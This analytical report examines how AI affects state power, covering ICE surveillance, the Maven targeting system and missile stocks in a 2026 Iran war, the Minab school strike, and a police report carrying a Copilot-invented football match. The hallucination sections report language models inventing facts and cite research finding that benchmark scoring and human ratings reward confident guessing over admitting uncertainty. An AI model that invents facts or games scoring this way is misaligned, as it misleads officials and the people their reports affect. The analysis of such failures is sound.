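Counting arrests may miss much of what surveillance does. According to TRAC, ICE was monitoring 183,181 people outside detention on 11 July 2026, nearly three for every person it held. Monitoring them takes no detention space, but it depends on people showing up when ICE tells them to, and ICE has been arresting people at check-ins. Anyone who expects to be arrested has a good reason to stay away, so ICE may be filling its beds while weakening its cheapest form of control.

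People may also leave the country out of fear. DHS has claimed that more than two million people have "self-deported", over four times the deportations in ICE's record year. The Miami Herald found that the department's budget documents contain no data or method for the figure, and tracking such departures was one of the things ICE wanted ImmigrationOS to do. If the figure were accurate, deterrence would matter far more than arrests.

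Salvaggio argues more broadly that once the government links tax, benefit and social media records, people will censor themselves because they fear an audit, an investigation or the loss of a service. The government can do all three without sending officers to detain anyone. An agency that pays a benefit can stop it electronically, and one that issues visas or travel permits can refuse them, much as officials in Henan used health codes to keep depositors at home. This gives the government power over the daily life of anyone whose income passes through a government account, and the number of officers does not limit that power.

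Writing in March 2025, Salvaggio was warning of a danger more than documenting harm. A federal judge had just declined to keep the administration's cost-cutting team out of Treasury data because the plaintiffs had shown only a risk of harm. Control through accounts also has limits, since it barely affects people who work for cash and claim no benefits. It can make staying in the country miserable, but it cannot physically remove anyone.

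Automation also removes a crude safeguard. When officers have to visit everyone on a list, the shortage of officers limits how many mistakes they can make in a day, but software that acts on accounts has no such limit. If a program checked 50 million benefit accounts and wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it could cut off 500,000 people overnight. A clerk would then have to review each file and restore the payment, and an agency that had automated the checks and cutoffs to save on staff might have few clerks left.

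## AI targeting and missile stocks in the 2026 Iran war

A missile can be used only once, unlike a police officer, who can make arrests day after day. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. A ceasefire halted the main fighting after 39 days. US forces used an AI platform to prepare their targets, and they fired several kinds of missile far faster than factories could replace them.

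### From a camera feed to a proposed strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, and the main contractor is Palantir, which also supplies ICE. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published a guide to the software. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a strike goes through roughly these steps:

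1. The system puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
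4. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
5. A unit fires, and analysts use the same feeds to judge the damage.

People still check the labels, choose the targets and approve the strikes. During the war Maven also used Anthropic's Claude, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Language models like Claude let users ask questions about the data in ordinary language, and can search for patterns across thousands of detections.

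Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, says that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the assembling, the same analysts could do at most about 33 times as much analysis (1/0.03), unless they also analysed faster.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people, where the older cell had more than 2,000. This much-quoted comparison comes from Probasco's study of how the corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

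The claim therefore describes exercises held before the Iran war, which started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The organisers know what each target is, so an exercise can show how quickly a cell works but is a poor test of whether old intelligence files are correct. The comparison also covers only one cell, not everyone who worked on targets in 2003. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed against Iran.

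Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, has since made the more modest claim that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's summary of an Economist investigation. A tenfold reduction is well within the limit that Cukor's figures imply, while a hundredfold reduction is three times that limit.

Even the larger saving is small in money terms. If each person cost $150,000 a year, replacing 2,000 people with 20 would save about $32 million over 39 days, the price of nine Tomahawk cruise missiles. The main benefit is speed. The armed forces also seem to be using Maven to do more rather than to employ fewer people. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September.

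### Targets proposed and targets struck

Maven can propose targets much faster than forces can hit them. It can nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Probasco describes an army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, where a decision can mean choosing or dismissing a target. At that rate, a cell could decide on 13,000 targets in 13 hours, whereas US forces took 39 days to strike that many.

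They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and settled at 300 to 500 a day after day 10, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. For the rest of the campaign, military announcements give running totals. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, noted a US total of more than 2,000 after four days. The total had passed 5,000 after ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, and 10,000 by 23 March, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts the final figure at more than 13,000. Dividing the increase between totals by the number of days elapsed gives a rough daily pace.

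| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5–10 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Days 11–24 | 5,000 | 360 |
| Days 25–39 | 3,000 | 200 |

CSIS's guide to Maven says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. But according to CSIS's analysis of the air campaign, US forces were using a target list that Central Command had built over a long time. Maven helped planners finish that list quickly, and ships and aircraft were already in position. The first day is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI can find new targets.

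The later pace of strikes is a better guide to what more capable AI could change. CSIS attributes the slowdown partly to the need to maintain aircraft and rest their crews, who had flown more than 10,000 combat flights by 23 March. Better targeting software would not remove those needs. CSIS also thinks that planners had used up most of the original target list, and that each new target took time to identify, check and turn into an attack plan. Because this is information work, a more capable AI might have increased the number of daily strikes until a shortage of rested crews and working aircraft prevented further increases.

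### Missile stocks and factories

The Pentagon classifies the size of its missile stocks, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents. It adds up the missiles delivered over the past 20 years, then subtracts 5 per cent for training and testing, along with any missiles that the US fired in earlier wars or gave to Ukraine. The table shows the Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, and the Tomahawk, which ships and submarines fire at targets about 1,000 miles away.

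| | Stock before the war | Used | Output per year | Planned output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 2,200 | 1,000–1,400 by late July | about 600 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD | 452 | up to about 220 | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | about 3,000 | more than 1,000 | about 60 | more than 1,000 |

Most of these figures come from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*, which draws on CSIS and the manufacturers' contracts. The range for Patriots used is from Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026). The Tomahawk stock follows from the estimate in CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* that the war used about a third of it.

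Other estimates of missile use and remaining stocks differ. CSIS estimated that fewer than 840 Patriots remained on 27 July. According to the Arabic-language site Elbalad News, the New York Times later reported that the Pentagon had used more than 1,500 and had fewer than 1,700 left. The two estimates may include different versions of the missile, but by either one, about half the stock or more is gone. CNN's sources said nearly 80 per cent of THAAD interceptors had been used, while CSIS estimated up to 48 per cent.

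The Pentagon also receives fewer missiles than the US produces, because about half of the new Patriots go to allies. It has received no THAAD interceptors since August 2023, and deliveries should resume by April 2027. Analysts cited by Gulf News think the Pentagon gets about 15 Tomahawks a month, which is more than the annual figure in the table implies. Even at that rate, replacing 1,000 would take more than five years.

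In July, CBS News' *Rapid pace of interceptor and precision-guided weapons use worries Trump administration* reported that industry could not build missiles fast enough to sustain the war's early rate of use. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran that month because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The Pentagon had also moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East. If the report about July is right, the United States had targets and could find more, but it held back because it might not have been able to defend its forces and allies against retaliation.

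The White House denies there is a shortage. A spokeswoman said the military has "more than enough" to meet the president's objectives, according to Fakti.bg's *White House rejects reports of missile shortages due to Iran*. CSIS partly agrees. It thinks the United States has enough munitions for any plausible war with Iran, but it worries about a war with China, for which many analysts thought the stocks were too small even before the first strike on Iran.

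More money cannot rebuild missile stocks quickly. *Last Rounds?* reports that manufacturers now take 36 months or more to deliver the first missile of an order, up from about 24, and then another year to complete the order. The supply of solid rocket motors limits production the most. CSIS expects stocks of Patriots, THAADs and Tomahawks to take at least three years to return to their pre-war levels, assuming factories expand roughly as planned.

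Some of this shortage resulted from policy choices. After the Cold War the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge, and the number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5. The armed services also tended to prioritise buying ships and aircraft over munitions. Better forecasts in 2016 might have led officials to order more missiles, though CSIS notes that many analyses had already shown a need for larger stocks.

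### Did AI save missiles or use them up?

The number of weapons a campaign uses is the number of targets struck multiplied by the average number of weapons used on each. AI can raise the first number and lower the second. If Maven let US forces strike twice as many targets and cut the weapons needed for each by a fifth, they would still use 60 per cent more weapons (2 × 0.8 = 1.6).

The rate of Tomahawk use suggests that faster targeting may have led the US to fire missiles more quickly. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that US ships and submarines fired about 850 Tomahawks in the first month, compared with 288 during the 42-day campaign against Iraq in 1991. That is about four times as many a day. Before Maven, planners might have struggled to prepare enough targets for so many missiles. But 1991 was the Tomahawk's first war, and in 2026 the administration had demanded an overwhelming opening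 assault, so much of the increase may have had nothing to do with AI.

One plausible way that better targeting saved missiles is by helping US forces destroy Iran's air defences sooner. Aircraft could then fly over Iran and drop bombs with JDAM guidance kits, which cost less than $100,000 each, instead of firing missiles from a distance at around $3.5 million each. CSIS attributes this switch to the destruction of the air defences, but does not say how much Maven contributed to that destruction.

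Strikes on launchers also left fewer Iranian missiles to shoot down. CSIS counts 500 ballistic missiles fired by Iran in the first four days, or 125 a day. Ynet's *US officials fear missile interceptor shortage could force premature end to war* quotes an official who said that stopping one often takes two or three interceptors. Stopping all 125 would take 250 to 375 interceptors a day, which would have used up the entire US stock of Patriots and THAADs in 7 to 11 days. This exaggerates the danger somewhat, because Israel, the Gulf states and US warships also had interceptors. After launches fell by 90 per cent, the same stock could have lasted for months.

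The reason launches fell is unclear. Israel reported that 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by day 16, but CSIS and analysts quoted by Military Times think Iran may also have been saving its missiles. US intelligence now estimates that Iran has 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles left, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran’s Missiles. China’s Will Be a Far Greater Challenge*. Iran reportedly had about 2,500 missiles at the start of March, so much of its arsenal seems to have survived or been replaced.

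AI probably both saved missiles and caused them to be used up faster, but the public evidence cannot show which effect was larger. Researchers would need to know how many weapons were fired at each target and what share of strikes hit something of military value. They would also need a similar campaign without Maven for comparison. The Pentagon has published neither figure for this war.

### The school in Minab

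On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Early reports attributed the strike to outdated coordinates. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation described a longer series of mistakes. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account.

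The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's playground markings in 2018. A US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building in later years but did not update that database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility when the war began.

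The error was in the input data. The records Maven received listed a military base that was no longer there, and investigators have found no evidence that the software malfunctioned. The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had selected, and the people there had no chance to point out the mistake.

AI still played a part through the way people used it. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence, according to the officials. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence. Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The order for a huge opening attack also left less time for checks. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the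 danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

At two hours per target, those checks would have taken 2,000 hours for all 1,000 targets struck on the first day, or about one person's working year. The two Tomahawks that hit the school cost around $7 million, far more than a reviewer's annual salary. The shortage of reviewers therefore resulted from policy and haste rather than any material limit.

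Better AI could probably have prevented this error, since the information needed to catch it already existed but had not been combined. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have already found some anomalies. A more capable system might have compared the database with recent images and flagged the football pitch at a site listed as military. Such a system would make working fast less dangerous, but officers would have to act on its warnings even when their superiors wanted 1,000 strikes by the next morning.

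United Nations investigators found in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the White House dismissed the UN body that received the findings.

### Speed as military power

Faster targeting can make a force more powerful without adding to its stock of weapons, so the shortage of missiles does not show that the extra speed added little. A mobile launcher may stay in one place for less than an hour. If planners need three hours to locate it and assign an aircraft, more bombs will not help them hit it. Cutting the process to 20 minutes lets them hit such targets with the same aircraft and bombs.

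Heinrichs gives the best evidence for this view in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*. She shows that Iranian launches fell by about 90 per cent within the first 100 hours and stayed low, and she credits the joint US-Israeli force with the drop. A slower campaign might have destroyed just as many launchers, but Iran would have had more time to use them. A fast opening can therefore be worth far more than the same number of strikes over several weeks, even if it empties the attackers' missile stocks.

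Tactical speed had less effect on the outcome of the war. Just Security described the air campaign as tactically impressive, but noted that the Strait of Hormuz was closed and Iran was retaliating across the region. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He then asked whether the military had the supply chains to sustain such a conflict for months or years, and called that a challenge. He also wants to use AI to plan supplies, which could help officials order the right parts years earlier. His colleague James Mazol added that the Pentagon is also short of secure computing power, which is a physical limit on its AI.

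Cheap weapons could ease the shortage of missiles more directly. The United States copied Iran's Shahed-136 drone to make LUCAS, which costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles. One JASSM, a long-range missile launched from aircraft, costs $2.6 million, enough to buy 74 of these drones. Together the drones would carry nearly 3,000 pounds of explosives, compared with the missile's 1,000. US forces used LUCAS in combat for the first time in this war but had too few to match Iran's salvos. In May the Pentagon announced framework agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026).

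This would raise a physical limit rather than just stretch existing stocks, but AI has not been the main cause so far. The drone design came from Iran, which reportedly builds 10,000 drones a month. Cheap drones are also an imperfect substitute, because no number of 40-pound warheads can destroy a deep bunker. CSIS knows of no good replacement for Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. Bombs are plentiful, but aircraft must get close to drop them. *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026) reports CSIS's warning that US forces may have to fall back on munitions with a range of under 300 miles. That is manageable over Iran, where US aircraft fly fairly freely, but would be much more dangerous near China.

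If factories produce cheap long-range weapons in large numbers, targeting will become more valuable. The 1,000 Tomahawks that US forces fired cost about $3.5 billion, which would buy 100,000 LUCAS drones. Even at five drones per target, planners would need 20,000 targets, about 50% more than US forces struck in the whole campaign. Finding and checking that many would again be mostly information work.

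## Invented facts in official reports

The Pentagon's database was out of date about the school in Minab, but it listed a base that had once existed. A language model can also give officials a claim that was never true. In 2025 one such hallucination sat in an English police force's files for seven weeks before it reached the panel that decided who could attend a football match, though a phone call would have exposed it. AI makes reports much less work to write, but how much labour it saves a state depends on how much checking those reports need.

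### A match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Maccabi's fans could not get tickets because the city council's safety advisory group had told Aston Villa on 16 October not to give them any. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban.

The decision drew heavy criticism, and on 24 October the force gave the panel a written report to support it. According to the report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match, and West Ham played Olympiacos of Greece that day.

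Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, later told MPs that the match got into the report through an error on 5 September (Guildford, 2026). An intelligence manager had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to look up when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Another officer searched Google for the same thing. The manager emailed Copilot's result to the silver commander, the officer who plans how to police an event, and the match went into the plan. On 17 September the manager repeated the claim at the first meeting of the senior officers in charge. Five weeks later it was in the report for the panel, where it looked like any other police intelligence.

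### Who could have caught it

Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that if the force thought Maccabi's fans were dangerous, it should have asked London's Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved at the West Ham match. The Metropolitan Police would have replied that there had been no such match. Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job* quotes his evidence.

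The force also had people whose job was to check intelligence. Sir Andy Cooke, who was then responsible for inspecting police forces as chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that some of the report's contents had bypassed these checks. The officer leading on intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report, though the most senior level of the force apparently approved it.

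The panel did not challenge the force either. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticises the panel for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

Even after newspapers questioned the report, the force took weeks to find the cause. On 1 December Guildford told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and somebody had found the match on Google. He learned about Copilot three days later. The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee thought he should have found out. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

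### What the invention changed

The West Ham match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report, and the only one he traced to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. Maccabi had played Ajax there in November 2024, and serious disorder broke out around the match.

| What the force told the panel | What Cooke's inspectors found |
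|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

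People made at least some of these errors without AI. The Dutch commanders say they did mention 5,000 officers, but for an Israeli match in Paris. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". The force also had the official Dutch reports, which gave the correct account of the canal. Cooke blames confirmation bias, meaning officers too readily accepted whatever fitted their view of Maccabi's fans. With a model that never hallucinated, the West Ham match would not have appeared in the report, but officers could still have misused the Paris figure.

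The invented match probably did not cause the ban. The panel made its decision after oral briefings that did not mention the match, and it received the written report eight days later. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct, says this report underpinned the ban, but it could only have affected the panel's decision when it considered the question again. Cooke thinks commanders would already have had the force's inaccurate claims in mind when they recommended the ban. But they would have learned little even from a real match in London unless they also knew how the fans had behaved there.

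Money may have mattered more. The force had considered other ways to handle the visiting fans. Police can, for example, keep them in a "bubble" away from everyone else. Cooke thinks the force might not have ruled such options out if it had been certain of a special government grant. Policing the match cost about £2 million even without Maccabi's fans. Accurate information would not have given the force money for more officers, though it might have shown that the force needed fewer.

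The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament in January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, but she still called AI "an incredibly powerful tool" that the police should use (Parallel Parliament, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). Guildford retired that week (The Independent, *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*). His acting successor stopped the force from using Copilot (The Jewish Chronicle, *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*). In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and the staff member who had used AI. It alleges that the staff member did nothing to keep the false results out of briefings, but it has not yet reached any findings.

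In its final report in September, the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put strong quality checks around any intelligence produced with AI (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). It also called for guidance telling safety panels that a person must always verify material from an AI. These measures are sensible after what happened in Birmingham, but every check takes up somebody's time.

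### Deloitte's references and the veterans' contracts

In 2025 Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model and refunded the last instalment of its fee, but maintained that the findings and recommendations still held. Deloitte did not publicly blame the AI for the errors, but false references and quotations are typical AI hallucinations.

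In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a tool that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had used to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool had two kinds of error. It gave a language model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model hallucinated values that the contracts did not support. The model listed some 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

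The tool also labelled more than 2,000 contracts as suitable for cancellation. Many of those labels were poor judgments rather than invented facts. The model had to identify services the department could do without, but its instructions included little information about how the department worked. A model that read every contract value correctly could still have made the same bad recommendations.

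### Why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of existing text. This works well for anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling. But a person's birthday can't be predicted from their name or job, so if the training text never mentions it, the model has 365 plausible answers and no basis for choosing between them.

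Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

After the first stage of training, a model's hallucination rate on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

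The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to see new ones. The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the real rate of invented facts may be higher.

*PhantomBench* (2026) similarly reports that models are more likely to invent information about a concept the rarer it is in their training text, and that they respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones. This may be why models can answer a question about a football fixture incorrectly. Match reports describe games that took place, but hardly any text records that West Ham did not play Maccabi on a given day.

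The bound does not apply to every possible AI. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Developers could teach a model when to give this answer during the second stage of training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them from doing so. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore always scores at least as well as answering "I don't know", and even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure ranks higher.

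*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. People often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so this training can also reward invented facts stated confidently.

Vempala's talk on the same research, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes giving one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. If an error loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point and 90 per cent for a penalty of nine. A police force that wanted answers only above 99 per cent confidence would need a penalty of 99 points.

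This would reduce inventions but leave more questions unanswered. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* holds that some rate of hallucination is unavoidable. The argument is convincing for a system that has to answer every question. A system that may decline to answer can avoid inventing the West Ham match, but an officer would then have to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK.

### How often current models do it

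Published error rates range from about a fifth to well over half, largely because the tests count different things. The tests also use difficult questions, so none of them measures how common errors are in ordinary office work.

| Test | Model | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | about 60% |
| HalluHard, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | about 30% |
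| HalluHard, early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 53.8% |
| HalluHard, early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 38.2% |
| AA-Omniscience, March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | No | 22% |
| AA-Omniscience, mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | No | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience 1.1, autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | No | score of 54 |

HalluHard measures how often models give unsupported information in conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. It starts with 950 questions, and another model asks two follow-up questions after each one, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The models in the table are now several generations old, so the effect of search is more informative than the rates.

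Search reduced some errors much more than others. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5's references failed a check that the source existed 38.6 per cent of the time without search and 7 per cent with it. The source did not support the claim 83.9 per cent of the time without search and 29.5 per cent with it. Search would therefore probably have prevented most of the false references in a report like Deloitte's. It is less reliable at preventing invented details attributed to real sources, which are also harder for readers to spot.

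AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without looking anything up. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model doesn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that Grok gave a wrong answer in about one in five such cases, a record low at the time.

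Claude Opus 5's rate of 50 per cent means that when it did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer half the time and declined to answer the other half. If a model with this rate answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20 questions, so a quarter of its answers are wrong. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the rate was 14 points higher than for the previous model because Opus 5 answered more often when unsure. Its overall score on the test still rose by 7 points.

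Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives the most recent result as a score rather than an error rate. The model came first with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The test's original scoring adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under that scoring, a model could reach 54 by answering 77 per cent correctly and 23 per cent wrongly, or by answering 54 per cent correctly and declining the rest. An official would much rather rely on the second model, but could not identify it from the score alone.

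### What checking costs

Suppose a government's staff write 10,000 reports a year and spend two hours on each, or 20,000 hours in all. If an AI drafts the reports instead and staff spend half an hour checking each one, the checking still takes 5,000 hours. Working the same 20,000 hours, they can produce at most four times as many reports as before, even though drafting takes them no time.

Suppose also that 3 per cent of the drafts contain an invented fact and that checkers catch nine in ten of those drafts. Then 30 of the 300 flawed drafts get through. The table compares this case with some alternatives.

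| Method | Hours of checking | Flawed reports left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 300 |
| One check of every report | 5,000 | 30 |
| Two independent checks of every report | 10,000 | 3 |
| AI marks 1,000 reports as doubtful, including 270 of the flawed ones, and staff check only those | 500 | 57 |
| A better AI invents something in 0.3% of reports, and nobody checks | 0 | 30 |

A model that flags its likely errors saves staff a lot of work. In the fourth row, staff do a tenth of the checking and miss only 27 more flawed reports. This is a practical reason to prefer models that flag uncertainty, even if they answer fewer questions.

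Second checks are rarely as independent as assumed in the table. Several people in Birmingham handled the claim about the West Ham match, and each seems to have relied on the person before them. A catch rate of nine in ten may also be optimistic. If a report makes 20 factual claims, a half-hour check allows 90 seconds for each, which is enough to confirm that a court judgment exists but not to read it and see whether it supports the claim.

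Checking also becomes harder to justify as models improve. When 3 per cent of reports are flawed, staff spend about 19 hours for every flawed report they catch. At 0.3 per cent they spend 185 hours, mostly reading reports that are fine. Managers will be tempted to stop checking, and often they will be right to. In the last row, no more errors remain than after a full round of checks on the worse model. But an average does not show how much harm each error does. A wrong date in a press summary hardly matters, while an invented conviction in a fugitive's file could lead officers to break down a door with weapons drawn.

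AI-drafted reports should be compared with reports that people write, which also contain errors. If 1 per cent of the old reports had a serious mistake, the government used to send out 100 flawed reports a year. With AI drafts and one round of checks, it would send out 30 reports with invented facts and use a quarter of the labour. The comparison would also have to include any other mistakes in the AI drafts, such as the poor judgments about veterans' contracts.

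Errors matter more when each step of a task depends on the one before. If a task has 100 steps and each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them go right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent. A check after each step that catches and corrects nine errors in ten has the same effect as cutting the model's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

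The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them later. But a model may correct a mistake from step 12 at step 40, which improves the odds. Or it may base the next 60 steps on the mistake, much as the silver commander's plan and the report for the panel both relied on one Copilot search.

### Is hallucination a passing defect?

Most of this problem is probably temporary. The hallucination rate on HalluHard without search fell from 71.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 53.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and search reduced it further. Changing how tests score uncertainty also costs little compared with training a model. An AI that still invented facts freely would not be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

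Hallucination matters least where a computer can check the result. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again without taking up anyone's time. Software tests check code in a similar way, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to test.

Some official work can use the same approach. Fairly simple software could have caught the best-known invention in each of these three cases by comparing the West Ham match with published fixture lists, looking up Deloitte's references in a library catalogue and checking the veterans' contracts against spending records. This supports the view that checking will eventually need much less human labour than the example of 10,000 reports suggests.

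Claims about particular people and events will be the hardest to automate. The training text often has little or nothing about them, so the model has to rely on records it looks up, which may be incomplete. These claims also affect people who may never learn what a report contains about them. *PhantomBench* raises a similar concern about medicine and law, where specialised terms are common and people turn to a model because they lack the expertise to judge its answer.

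Some claims have no adequate record. West Midlands Police changed its plans for Maccabi's fans after a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October 2025 and a review of official Dutch reports. Nobody recorded the call. An officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said. An AI could have compared the email with the Dutch reports and pointed out the contradictions, but someone would still have had to call the commanders again to find out which version was right.

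## Replacing officials with AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps on its own, whereas the officers in Birmingham used AI to look something up and then acted on the answer themselves. To renew a trade licence, for example, an agent might check the tenancy contract, take the payment and issue the new licence. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that agents would be doing half of its federal government's work within two years.

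States have always needed large numbers of people who are able and willing to carry out orders. A ruler can have enough money, vehicles and weapons and still fail because the people who should use them are incompetent, steal or refuse to obey. Better information about the population does little to supply competent, obedient officials, but AI agents might remove the need for them if they can do officials' jobs.

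### What the UAE plan covers

The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the plan would move half of government sectors and services to AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The deadline is April 2028. Ministers and agency heads have a personal stake in meeting it because the government will judge them partly by how quickly they adopt the new systems.

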